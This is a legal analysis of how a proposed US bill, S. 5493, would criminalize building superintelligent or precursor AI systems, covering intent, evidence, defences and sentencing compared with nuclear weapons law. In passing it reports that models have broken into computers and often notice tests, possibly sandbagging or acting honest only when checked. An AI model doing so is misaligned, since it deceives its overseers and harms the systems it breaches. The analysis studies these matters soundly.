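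Sanders and Casar did not mention the responsible corporate officer doctrine in the summary, and none of the reports says the bill text invokes it. Congress wrote it into the Clean Water Act's criminal provisions by defining "person" to include "any responsible corporate officer". The definition in S. 5493 might do the same. Reason also specifically mentions "policymakers at federally chartered AI companies" when discussing the criminal penalties, so the bill may have a special rule for senior decision-makers. The content of any such rule has not been checked.

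Even an express reference to responsible officers would probably not make an executive guilty without personal knowledge. In *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Co.* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned a company president's conviction under a hazardous-waste law that required knowledge. The trial judge had let the jury infer that knowledge from the president's position and awareness of earlier violations, but the appeals court held that these were not enough to prove it. If S. 5493 requires at least recklessness, prosecutors would likewise have to show that the executive personally knew of the risk.

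### Recklessness, knowledge and willfulness

Reason reports a recklessness standard, but its exact wording has not been checked. Suppose, for example, that a team lead is halfway through a training run when an automated test shows that the model broke into a copy of a company's network in 3 of 20 attempts. The lead lets the run continue for two more weeks. Whether this is a crime depends on what the lead was thinking and on which mental state the law requires.

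| What the team lead thought | Guilty if the law requires recklessness? | Guilty if it requires knowledge? | Guilty if it requires willfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can hack, and continuing is illegal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model can hack, but the law covers only released models | Yes | Yes | No |
| The result may well be real, but checking it would cost a day | Yes | No | No |
| The test is broken, because this model can barely write code | No | No | No |

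Willfulness has several meanings in federal law. The table uses the one from *Bryan v. United States* (1998), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who sold guns without a licence. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew which law he was breaking.

Recklessness also depends on whether the lead had a good reason for taking the risk. Repeating the test would have taken a day, and saving a day is a poor reason to ignore the risk. If the lead had asked the security team to repeat the test and the team had wrongly cleared the model, prosecutors would probably fail. They would also fail if the lead had never opened the test report and had no reason to expect bad news. That might be negligent, but in criminal law a reckless person must normally be aware of the risk. Civil courts sometimes apply a stricter rule, under which a person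 can be reckless for failing to notice an obvious danger. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). Because the bill doesn't define recklessness, a criminal court would probably require awareness.

More importantly, Reason does not specify which risk the defendant must have disregarded. The natural reading is the risk that a system has a banned trait. If prosecutors instead had to prove that the defendant disregarded a risk that people would be hurt, far fewer developers would be guilty, because many could say they had expected to keep the model safely under control.

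Recklessness would matter less for the pause, because developers who exceeded the computing threshold would almost always know it.

The standard might also explain why Cappelletti wrote that violations could bring up to 20 years "in some cases". Statutes often set a lower maximum for reckless offenders than for deliberate ones, and S. 5493 may too.

### Is recklessness too low a bar?

Reason counts the recklessness standard among the bill's main problems. Comparisons with other federal crimes partly support this objection. People who violate export controls can also go to prison for up to 20 years, but only if they acted willfully. Involuntary manslaughter, which covers many careless killings, carries a maximum of eight years. Under S. 5493, a researcher who recklessly built a banned model could face up to 20 years, even if the model never hurt anyone.

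The list of traits makes the problem worse. Anyone who trains an advanced model knows it may deceive people in some situations, because many existing models do. If knowing of that possibility were enough to make a developer reckless, the standard would hardly separate careless developers from careful ones. A careful developer would have to argue that the risk was small or that there was a good reason to take it. Jurors might not accept the second argument after Congress had banned the trait outright.

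A supporter of the bill could answer that industry leaders have publicly acknowledged the dangers. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for more government oversight, according to Cappelletti. Roll Call reported that Sanders called it "irresponsible" to let these leaders build more advanced products after admitting that the technology was slipping out of their control. Sanders was defending the bill as a whole, but his argument also bears on recklessness, since people who have described a danger cannot easily claim they were unaware of it.

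Such statements would be good evidence against the executives who made them, but they are usually about AI in general, and a prosecutor would have to prove that a defendant was aware of a risk that a particular model had a particular trait. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI researcher who endorsed the bill, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". If that were enough to prove recklessness, the bill's supporters inside AI companies would be among the easiest people to convict. Internal test results or a published estimate like METR's would be much better evidence.

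There is also a practical case for requiring only recklessness. Developers often can't be certain what a model can do until they have tested it thoroughly. If the law required knowledge, a company could avoid criminal liability by testing lightly and treating every bad result as doubtful. A few federal offences already combine recklessness with a 20-year maximum, including interfering with an aircraft's crew with "reckless disregard for the safety of human life". However, that offence also requires the interference to be willful, and the danger to passengers is far more immediate than the danger from a model that "could lead to" superintelligence.

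The objection is therefore strongest for the precursor ban and for junior staff. Congress could address much of it by keeping the 20-year maximum for people who knew that a system was banned and setting a lower maximum for those who were reckless.

### Defences and whistleblowers

Sanders and Casar's summary lists no defences, safe harbours or whistleblower protections. Reports on the bill text mention none either, though S. 5493 itself may contain some. Defendants could still use the defences that apply to federal crimes generally.

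Once the Department of Artificial Intelligence began approving developers' plans, the most useful defence would probably be that approval. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission had told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions, and the state then prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court reversed most of the convictions because the state had misled the witnesses. A developer whose plans the department had approved could make the same argument if it had described its plans honestly and followed them.

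Advice from a lawyer would help less. A developer whose lawyer said a model was legal might not be acting willfully, but could still be reckless about what the model could do.

Developers might argue that they had to break the law to prevent something worse, such as China building superintelligence first. Courts rarely accept this defence when Congress has already decided the question. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to let a cooperative distribute marijuana on grounds of medical necessity, because Congress had decided that the drug had no accepted medical use. By passing S. 5493, Congress would decide that banning superintelligence is worth the risk of another country building it first.

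Existing law would give some protection to employees who report their company. Retaliating against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence is a federal crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison. Firing an engineer for telling the FBI about a banned training run could be a crime even if S. 5493 did not mention whistleblowers. But the retaliation law does not cover an engineer who goes to a journalist.

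It also would not protect engineers from prosecution for their own part in the work. An engineer who reported a banned model after working on it for six months would be confessing to a possible felony. An employee who copied the weights as evidence might commit a new offence by possessing them. The Justice Department has dealt with a similar problem in price-fixing cases by promising leniency to the first company that confesses and to employees who cooperate. A comparable promise in S. 5493 would give engineers a much stronger reason to come forward.

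### Conduct outside the United States

Congress usually overcomes the presumption that a federal statute applies only within the United States by stating whom the law covers abroad. The biological weapons statute, for example, applies to offences committed anywhere in the world "by or against a national of the United States". Sanders and Casar's summary includes no such provision. Its only measures for conduct abroad are international agreements, coordination with allies and policies such as export controls. Roll Call reported that under the bill text the new department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence.

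If the bill text does not mention crimes abroad, courts would follow *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) and ask whether the conduct the statute targets took place in the United States. An investor who wired money from New York to a laboratory in Singapore would have funded the system from inside the country. A foreign company that rented chips in Texas would arguably have developed its model there. An American engineer who moved to Singapore and worked only on local computers probably could not be charged.

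Prosecutors might try to reach that engineer through *United States v. Bowman* (1922). The Supreme Court allowed a prosecution for a fraud planned at sea against a company owned by the US government, reasoning that some laws against crimes targeting the government would make little sense if they applied only inside the country. Prosecutors could point to the bill's definition of superintelligence, which, at least in the summary, includes systems able to overthrow that government. But *Bowman* concerned a fraud aimed directly at the government, so the argument for applying it to a laboratory that built a dangerous system without meaning to attack anyone is weaker.

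Even a law that clearly applied worldwide would be hard to enforce. Most extradition treaties cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries, so a country that allowed superintelligence research would normally refuse to hand over a researcher. The United States has no extradition treaty with China. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Such an agreement could help enforcement if it required other countries to criminalize the same conduct.

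## How prosecutors would prove that a system was banned

A trial under S. 5493 would often become a dispute between experts about what a model can do. Most of the precursor characteristics have no agreed test, whereas a laboratory can confirm that a white powder is cocaine. The government would also have to find out about the model before it could prosecute.

### From detection to referral

The bill gives most of this work to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, but the department would settle much of the detail later in its own rules.

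| Step | What the department or company would do | Known from | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | Company submits them before starting work | Roll Call, on the bill text | Contents, which the rules would set |
| Monitoring | Department watches the most advanced systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" | Sanders and Casar, in the summary | Whether officials could enter laboratories or demand data |
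| Model review | Department approves a system before public release | Roll Call, on the bill text | Tests and pass marks, which the rules would set |
| Referral to prosecutors | No report describes this step | None | Whether the bill departs from ordinary practice |
| Trial | No report describes special rules of evidence | None | Whether the bill departs from ordinary practice |

Review before public release would catch some banned models too late, because companies use new models internally first. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a model can already be helping to develop its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. A company that lied in its plans might keep such a model secret until an employee reported it or it did damage outside the company.

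Monitoring would close this gap only if officials could see what happens inside the laboratories. No report mentions a power to inspect premises, demand a model's weights or make companies report incidents, and the bill text has not been checked for one. A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes part of such a power. It would make developers of the most advanced systems disclose data, weights and architecture before deployment, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence.

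Even with an inspection clause, officials would usually need a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let federal safety inspectors search an Idaho plumbing and electrical business without one. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards.

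An agency that finds evidence of a crime normally refers it to the Justice Department, whose prosecutors may decline the case. The FBI can investigate without a referral. It would probably have to do so at first, because the pause would start before the new department had any staff.

A grand jury could then demand emails, training logs and test results. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), executives could not withhold company records on the ground that the records incriminated them personally. Investigators with a search warrant could copy the model itself, which matters because companies often update their models and a later version might behave differently.

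Prosecutors could probably also use what the company had told the department. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court reinstated the convictions of two executives even though the government had first questioned their company in a civil case. The Court suggested it might have decided differently if the government had brought the civil case only to gather evidence for the prosecution. Lying in the company's plans would be a separate federal crime, with a maximum sentence of five years.

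### What the jury could hear

Violations of the pause would be the easiest to prove. An expert could calculate the size of a training run from the logs and the invoices for rented chips, and the main question would be whether the total reached 10^25 operations.

To prove a violation of the precursor ban, prosecutors would need evidence of a model's abilities. If department staff tested a model and reported that it had a listed trait, prosecutors could not simply give the jury the report. The testers would have to testify. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not rely on a laboratory's certificates to prove that a substance was cocaine, because the defendant had a right to question the analysts. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must also disclose important evidence that favours the defence, which could include tests the model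 had failed.

The judge would first decide whether the experts' methods were reliable enough to present to the jury. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone has tested a method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong and how widely the field accepts it. DNA analysis does well on these criteria, but tests of AI are newer and rarely have a known error rate. A judge would probably admit a careful test anyway and let the defence expose its weaknesses in cross-examination.

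A company's own documents might persuade jurors more than any outside expert. Prosecutors can generally use a company's statements against the company, but not automatically against an engineer who had no part in making them.

### A worked example: accelerating AI research

The first trait on the bill's list is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. If the bill had been law in October 2026 and prosecutors had charged Anthropic over the strongest model its staff were then using, the prosecutors' best public evidence would have been METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

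METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment and took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, but they did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models themselves.

Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score. They compared the rise in this score since October 2025 with its rise between March 2024 and October 2025:

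recent rise per year ÷ earlier rise per year ≈ 1.9

Anthropic's models had therefore improved almost as much in one year as they previously would have in two. The 95% confidence interval for the speedup ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times. After weighing other evidence, most of the team put the overall speedup at about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

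Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a revised forecast of AI progress, that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. One way to reach that figure is to raise 2 to the power of 0.8. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for METR's low figure of 1.3, and about 2.4 for its high figure of 3.

#### The case for the prosecution

A prosecutor would say that making progress 70% faster is a great acceleration by any ordinary standard, and would cite Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic would reach it when progress was twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI was a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently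 meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it. The prosecutor could argue that if Anthropic calls a doubling dramatic, a slightly smaller increase is at least great.

The prosecutor would also compare two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, Brinsa reports, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

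A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low and found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both the review and the private report would help show what executives knew and what the models could do.

#### The case for the defence

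The defence would point out that the bill bans a system with a listed trait, whereas METR measured how fast Anthropic as a whole was improving. That pace reflected all of the company's models, staff and experiments together. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The estimate is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When the evaluators included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also have made the later rise look bigger. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the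 evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not reflect more complex work.

Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are some of the most striking evidence, but also some of the weakest. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, Anthropic's staff estimated that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. People are bad at judging such speedups. In an experiment with experienced programmers, METR (2025) found that AI tools made tasks take 19% longer, even though the programmers believed the tools were speeding them up. The experiment used early-2025 tools, so it shows how unreliable such impressions are but doesn't measure how useful AI is now. In May, METR (2026) had also concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing.

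Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

A trial might include evidence the public has not seen, because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Prosecutors could subpoena the redacted evidence, and the judge could restrict who saw it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so some of it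 might help the defence.

#### Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Anthropic's lawyers would cite this to argue that advanced models do not necessarily make research much faster. A prosecutor would answer that DeepMind described different models at a different company, whereas METR had examined Anthropic's own data.

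The defence could also cite tests of whether models can automate research. Epoch AI, the research group that designed the original capabilities index, published one such test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the same month. A model that failed such a test would be hard to describe as able to automate research. A prosecutor would reply that the trait also covers models that "greatly accelerate" research, and a model can make human researchers much faster without being able to replace them.

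#### How a jury might decide

The defence has the better case on "automate", unless a court decides that automating part of the process is enough. Brinsa notes that METR mostly described AI helping people to do research, though Anthropic's staff saw early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. A prosecutor could argue that this was partial automation, and that so was the 26% of research and development work that Anthropic's AI completed with only high-level supervision.

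The result on "greatly accelerate" depends on a threshold that no report mentions. If "greatly" meant that AI alone had to double the pace, METR's central estimate would fall short, and a jury should acquit on the public evidence. If a 20% increase were enough, even METR's low figure would probably meet the threshold. If the law required a 50% increase, jurors might well believe that Anthropic had reached that threshold and still have a reasonable doubt.

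### Would today's leading models be illegal?

Reason argues that current models would be banned, because the bill's sponsors said these models could automate AI research and hack into computers, and either ability is enough.

The argument is valid, but it relies on a senator's press release, which would prove little in court. Jurors would probably never hear it, because it is not evidence of what a particular model can do. A judge might consider it when deciding what "automate" means, since it suggests that the sponsors wanted a broad meaning. But many judges give such political statements little weight, and courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal law's meaning in the defendant's favour.

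The claim about hacking has much better support, because prosecutors could show the jury actual break-ins. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited several that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged.

The defence could argue that a model that broke into a computer while attempting its assigned task had not circumvented any restriction. This argument would work only if "restrictions" meant limits that a developer places on its model. If the word includes passwords and other barriers on the target computer, almost any successful break-in would circumvent a restriction.

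Reason's conclusion is therefore probably right for the leading models of late 2026, but more because of hacking than research. Prosecutors would still have to prove the defendant's mental state, and companies might be able to remove a model's ability to hack. Sanders and Casar wrote in their summary that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they seem to have expected developers to repair some models instead of destroying them.

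### Why capability is hard to prove

What a model can do depends on the tools and instructions it has. A model in an ordinary chat window might fail to break into a test network, then succeed once testers gave it hacking software, three days to work and a prompt telling it to record every failed attempt. The defence would argue that the testers had built a new system, while prosecutors would argue that the testers had only revealed what the model could already do.

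The summary's definition of superintelligence could lead to a similar dispute, because it includes systems that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed people. Suppose a model fell short of that level until experts retrained it. Most jurors would call the change easy if it took an afternoon and $200, but not if it took a large team two months and $5 million, even though a leading AI company might do such work routinely. The bill text may not include the phrase "can easily be modified".

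Chance also affects the results. If a model breaks into a test network in 3 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. One well-documented success is still enough to show that the model can break in, even if most attempts fail. This helps prosecutors prove that a model can hack, but it helps much less with research, where no single success would prove that a model greatly accelerates the whole process.

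Models also often notice that they are being tested, as the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well or do less than it can, so a test that finds nothing dangerous is weak evidence for the defence. The problem is worst for deception, because a model might be honest only when it expects to be checked. If a model attacked a computer because it took the attack for an exercise, the attack would be weaker evidence for the prosecution.

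Capability tests go out of date as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores no longer show which model is better, or by how much.

Prosecutors could get more direct evidence by commissioning an experiment. Researchers would work on a set of AI research tasks and be allowed to use the model on a random selection of them. An expert would then compare how long the tasks took with and without access to the model. Unlike METR's assessment, this would measure the effect of one system. But realistic research tasks can take months, and many of the people qualified to do them work for the defendant or its competitors.

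### Reaching a verdict

If the bill does not define "greatly", the judge would probably tell jurors to give the word its ordinary meaning. Different juries could then set different thresholds for competing companies.

Jurors might also disagree about which trait a model had. Six might be sure only that it could hack into computers, and the other six only that it could greatly accelerate research. In *Richardson v. United States* (1999), a drug case, the Supreme Court held that jurors had to agree on which specific violations the defendant had committed. But in *Schad v. Arizona* (1991), it upheld a murder conviction even though the jurors did not have to agree on whether the killing was premeditated or happened during a robbery. Courts would have to decide whether the six traits are separate elements or different ways of committing one crime. A prosecutor could avoid the question by charging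 a single trait, and for most leading models the safest choice would be hacking.

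## The 20-year maximum and the comparison with nuclear weapons law

In their summary, Sanders and Casar gave a maximum sentence of 20 years but no minimum, and no report on the bill text mentions one. If the bill sets no minimum, the judge could impose any prison term up to 20 years, or no prison at all.

Federal law classifies felonies by maximum sentence, and a 20-year maximum makes a crime a Class C felony, the class for maximums of at least 10 but less than 25 years. Judges can normally give probation for a Class C felony, but not for the more serious Classes A and B. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld three years' probation for Brian Gall, who had helped sell ecstasy as a student. His crime also carried up to 20 years, but he had quit the drug ring long before prosecutors charged him and had since built a business. An engineer who had left a banned project early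 could ask for similar leniency.

The limit applies to each count, so someone convicted on several counts could face more than 20 years in total. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, received 25 years in 2024 because the judge ordered some terms to run one after another. Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, was convicted on four fraud counts that each carried up to 20 years, but a judge sentenced her in 2022 to just over 11 years.

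However, prosecutors could not multiply counts freely. In *Ball v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a man who had received a gun illegally could not also be convicted of possessing it, because receiving a gun necessarily means possessing it. A court might likewise allow only one conviction for developing and possessing the same model. A case involving two banned models would more clearly support two convictions.

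Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed since November 1987. Prisoners can still earn up to 54 days off for good behaviour for each year of their sentence:

20 × 54 = 1,080 days

Someone sentenced to the full 20 years would therefore serve about 17, or somewhat less with credits for taking part in prison programmes.

### Sentencing without a guideline

Federal judges usually start from guidelines written by the US Sentencing Commission, an agency within the judicial branch. Each guideline gives a crime a level, which rises or falls with the facts of the case. A table then converts the level and the defendant's criminal record into a sentencing range in months. Judges have been free to depart from that range since *United States v. Booker* (2005), but must still calculate it.

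No federal sentencing guideline covers building a banned AI system. The Sentencing Commission would probably write one if S. 5493 passed, but its amendments normally take effect only on 1 November, after Congress has had six months to reject them. Until then, judges would follow a catch-all rule for felonies that have no guideline. They would apply the most analogous guideline or, if none is close enough, rely on the general sentencing factors that Congress has set.

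Prosecutors might argue for the guideline on weapons of mass destruction, and the defence might argue for the one on evading export controls. For someone with no criminal record, these would give the following starting ranges, which include the usual reduction for pleading guilty but no other adjustments.

| Guideline the judge might borrow | After a trial | After a guilty plea |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, ordinary case | 15–21 months | 10–16 months |
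| Export controls, national security case | 63–78 months | 46–57 months |
| Weapons of mass destruction, no hostile intent | 78–97 months | 57–71 months |
| Weapons of mass destruction, intent to injure the United States or aid a foreign nation | 240 months | 240 months |

The last row would be higher without the 20-year limit. On these figures, a full 20-year sentence is realistic mainly for someone who meant to harm the country or help a foreign power. A developer who wanted only to beat a competitor would more likely face one to eight years.

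The defence could also argue that neither guideline fits. A developer who trained a model in California to sell to accountants, for example, would not have made a weapon or exported anything. If the judge agreed, there would be no guideline range, and the judge would set the sentence by weighing the seriousness of the crime, the defendant's history, the need to deter others and protect the public, and the sentences of similar offenders. The first defendants under S. 5493 would have no similar offenders to be compared with, so their sentences would be especially hard to predict.

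The judge could also find that the defendant had a more culpable state of mind than the conviction required. At sentencing, judges generally need only find that a fact is more likely than not, which is the standard used in civil cases. If a jury convicted a research lead for recklessly ignoring a test result, for example, the judge could find that the lead probably knew the model was banned and impose a longer sentence for that reason, up to the maximum.

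### Fines and supervised release

General federal law would let a judge fine an individual up to $250,000 for each felony, even if S. 5493 did not mention fines. It also allows a larger fine of up to twice the money gained from the crime or twice the loss it caused. If a founder made $3 million by selling shares after training a banned model, and prosecutors could link the profit to the crime, the limit would be $6 million.

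That rule covers gains by "any person", not just the defendant, so prosecutors might try to count the company's revenue from the model when fining an executive. They would have to prove the amount to the jury beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court required this for facts that raise a maximum fine. The judge could also refuse to use the alternative limit if working out the gain would make sentencing too complicated.

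After prison, someone convicted of a Class C felony can face up to three years of supervised release, living under conditions set by the judge and monitored by a probation officer. These conditions can include a ban on working in an occupation closely related to the crime, so a judge could bar a researcher from AI development for three years if a narrower condition would not protect the public. Someone who breaks the conditions could spend up to two more years in prison.

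Any different rules in S. 5493 itself would override these defaults. The reports mention no fines on individuals and no separate tiers of punishment, but the bill's penalty clause has not been checked for either. The strongest hint of tiers is the phrase "in some cases" in Cappelletti's report.

Tiered maximum sentences would affect the trial as well as sentencing. Suppose the bill set a 20-year maximum for people who knew a system was banned and a 5-year maximum for people who were reckless. Under *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the jury must find any fact that raises the maximum sentence, apart from a previous conviction, so a judge could no longer decide alone that a defendant knew the system was banned.

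### What nuclear weapons law actually provides

In their summary, Sanders and Casar called the 20-year term "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons" but did not name a law. The most obvious candidate is section 2122 of title 42 of the US Code, part of the Atomic Energy Act. OpenJurist's *42 USC 2122* shows that the section makes it a crime to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon. The section also covers making, possessing, importing and using one.

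Developing a nuclear weapon carries a minimum of 25 years in prison and a maximum of life, with a fine of up to $2 million, according to PolicyRisk's *§2272 Violation of specific sections*, a summary of the penalty section. The minimum rises to 30 years if the offender uses the weapon or threatens to, and the sentence is life if anyone dies. The normal minimum is therefore five years longer than the 20-year maximum for a single violation of S. 5493.

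Judges cannot give probation, and they can go below the 25-year minimum only if prosecutors request it because the defendant helped investigate or prosecute someone else.

The minimum dates from 2004, when Congress toughened several weapons laws after the September 11 attacks. Before then, developing an atomic weapon carried the penalty now in subsection (a) of the same section. OpenJurist's *42 USC 2272* gives that penalty as up to 10 years, or up to life for someone who intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The 20-year maximum would not have matched the old law exactly either.

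Several neighbouring laws come closer, as the table shows. The laws in all but the first three rows are in title 18 of the Code, which contains most federal crimes.

| Law | Conduct | Mental state | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272(b) | Developing or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| 42 U.S.C. 2272(a) | Possessing plutonium or enriched uranium, or building a reactor, without authorization | Willful | Up to 10 years; up to life with hostile intent |
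| 42 U.S.C. 2273(a) | Breaking parts of the Atomic Energy Act that have no penalty of their own | Willful | Up to 2 years; up to 20 with hostile intent |
| 18 U.S.C. 831 | Stealing, trafficking in or dangerously misusing nuclear material | Mostly intentional or knowing | Usually up to 20 years; up to life in some cases of death or serious injury |
| 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Helping a terrorist group or state sponsor of terrorism with a nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons programme | Willful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
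| 18 U.S.C. 175(a) | Developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon | Knowing | Up to life |
| 18 U.S.C. 175(b) | Possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification | Knowing | Up to 10 years |

"Hostile intent" in the table means an intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage.

Section 832(a) is probably the closest match to the bill, because it concerns weapons programmes and has the same 20-year maximum. But it applies only to people who help a designated terrorist organization or a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism. An American who built a nuclear weapon alone would instead violate section 2122 and face at least 25 years in prison.

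Section 831 also usually carries up to 20 years, but for dealing in the materials for a weapon. In 2025 Takeshi Ebisawa, whom prosecutors described as a leader in the Japanese yakuza, pleaded guilty under it to trafficking uranium and weapons-grade plutonium from Myanmar. The sponsors could also have had section 2273 in mind. According to GovInfo, it covers violations "for which no criminal penalty is specifically provided", with a maximum of 20 years if there was hostile intent and two years otherwise.

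The sponsors' claim is defensible if "related to" covers laws about nuclear material or terrorist programmes. Most readers would take it to mean the penalty for building a nuclear weapon, and on that reading it is wrong. The law treats nuclear weapons more severely than the claim suggests, so correcting it makes the bill's maximum look milder by comparison.

### Where the likeness fails

S. 5493 is the harsher law on mental state, however. If recklessness is enough, as Reason reports, a developer could go to prison without knowing that a model was banned. Section 2122 applies to someone who helps build an atomic weapon only if they do so knowingly. A machinist who carelessly made bomb parts, believing they were for a pump, would not be guilty under that section.

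Under section 831, recklessness can raise the maximum sentence to life in prison, but only if the offender committed a crime with nuclear material, showed extreme indifference to human life, and caused death or serious injury. No report mentions such conditions in S. 5493.

The Atomic Energy Act also defines an atomic weapon partly by its purpose. The device must use atomic energy, and its "principal purpose" must be to serve as a weapon or to help develop or test one. A power reactor contains nuclear material but is not a weapon, because its purpose is to make electricity. The reports mention no comparable test in the precursor ban, so a peaceful purpose might not protect a developer under S. 5493.

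Nuclear licensing is a closer parallel to the pause and the charters that would follow it. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a power reactor, and willfully building one without a licence is a crime. If there is no hostile intent, the maximum sentence is 10 years, half of what the sponsors propose for violating the pause.

Companies can lawfully own enriched uranium with a licence under the same system, and nuclear power stations run on it. S. 5493 would allow no licences for superintelligence, so it would be stricter than Gizmodo's comparison suggests, which was that the bill would make superintelligence "as legally taboo as enriched uranium".

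The comparison is closer for attempts. Anyone who attempts or conspires to develop an atomic weapon faces the same penalty as someone who succeeds, and according to the sponsors' summary, the AI ban also treats attempted violations as seriously as completed ones.

Some nuclear cases have ended in sentences far below these maximums. In 2010 prosecutors charged Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with conspiring to help develop an atomic weapon for Venezuela. His contact was an undercover FBI agent. Mascheroni pleaded guilty to other charges, including passing on secret nuclear data, and received five years. Szuhsiung Ho, an engineer, recruited American experts to help a Chinese state company with reactor technology without the U.S. government's permission. He received two years in 2017 for a crime with a maximum sentence of at least 10 years.

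Mascheroni's case also shows how a minimum sentence can affect the outcome even when no judge imposes it. A defendant facing at least 25 years has a strong reason to plead guilty to another charge. S. 5493 sets no minimum, so prosecutors would have less power to force such a plea, although the threat of several 20-year counts would still give them considerable power.

### Biological weapons as a closer model

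The biological weapons law is a better pattern for AI in one respect, because it deals with materials that have both peaceful and dangerous uses. It allows a sentence of up to life in prison for developing a germ for use as a weapon, and up to 10 years for knowingly possessing a germ of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

If Congress applied this pattern to AI, it could reserve the longest sentences for people who built a system to cause harm and set a lower maximum for those who possessed one without good reason. A safety laboratory studying a deceptive model could then explain to a jury why it had the model.

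Congress has treated one germ, the smallpox virus, more like a nuclear weapon. A 2004 law sets a minimum sentence of 25 years for anyone who knowingly makes or possesses the virus without government authority, whatever they meant to do with it. Supporters of S. 5493 could cite that law as a precedent for banning something purely because it is dangerous. But smallpox is a single, identifiable virus, whereas many different systems might fit the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence. The smallpox law also still requires that the person acted knowingly.

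### Other AI and technology measures

The closest existing match for the bill's maximum is in export control law. Section 4819 of title 50 sets a maximum of 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for willful violations. The law already applies to the AI industry. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in California charged two people under it with shipping advanced Nvidia chips to China without the required licences.

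Other AI measures differ widely in what they punish and how.

| Measure | Act punished | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5493 (bill) | Building superintelligence, violating the pause and probably building a precursor system | Recklessness, according to Reason | 20 years |
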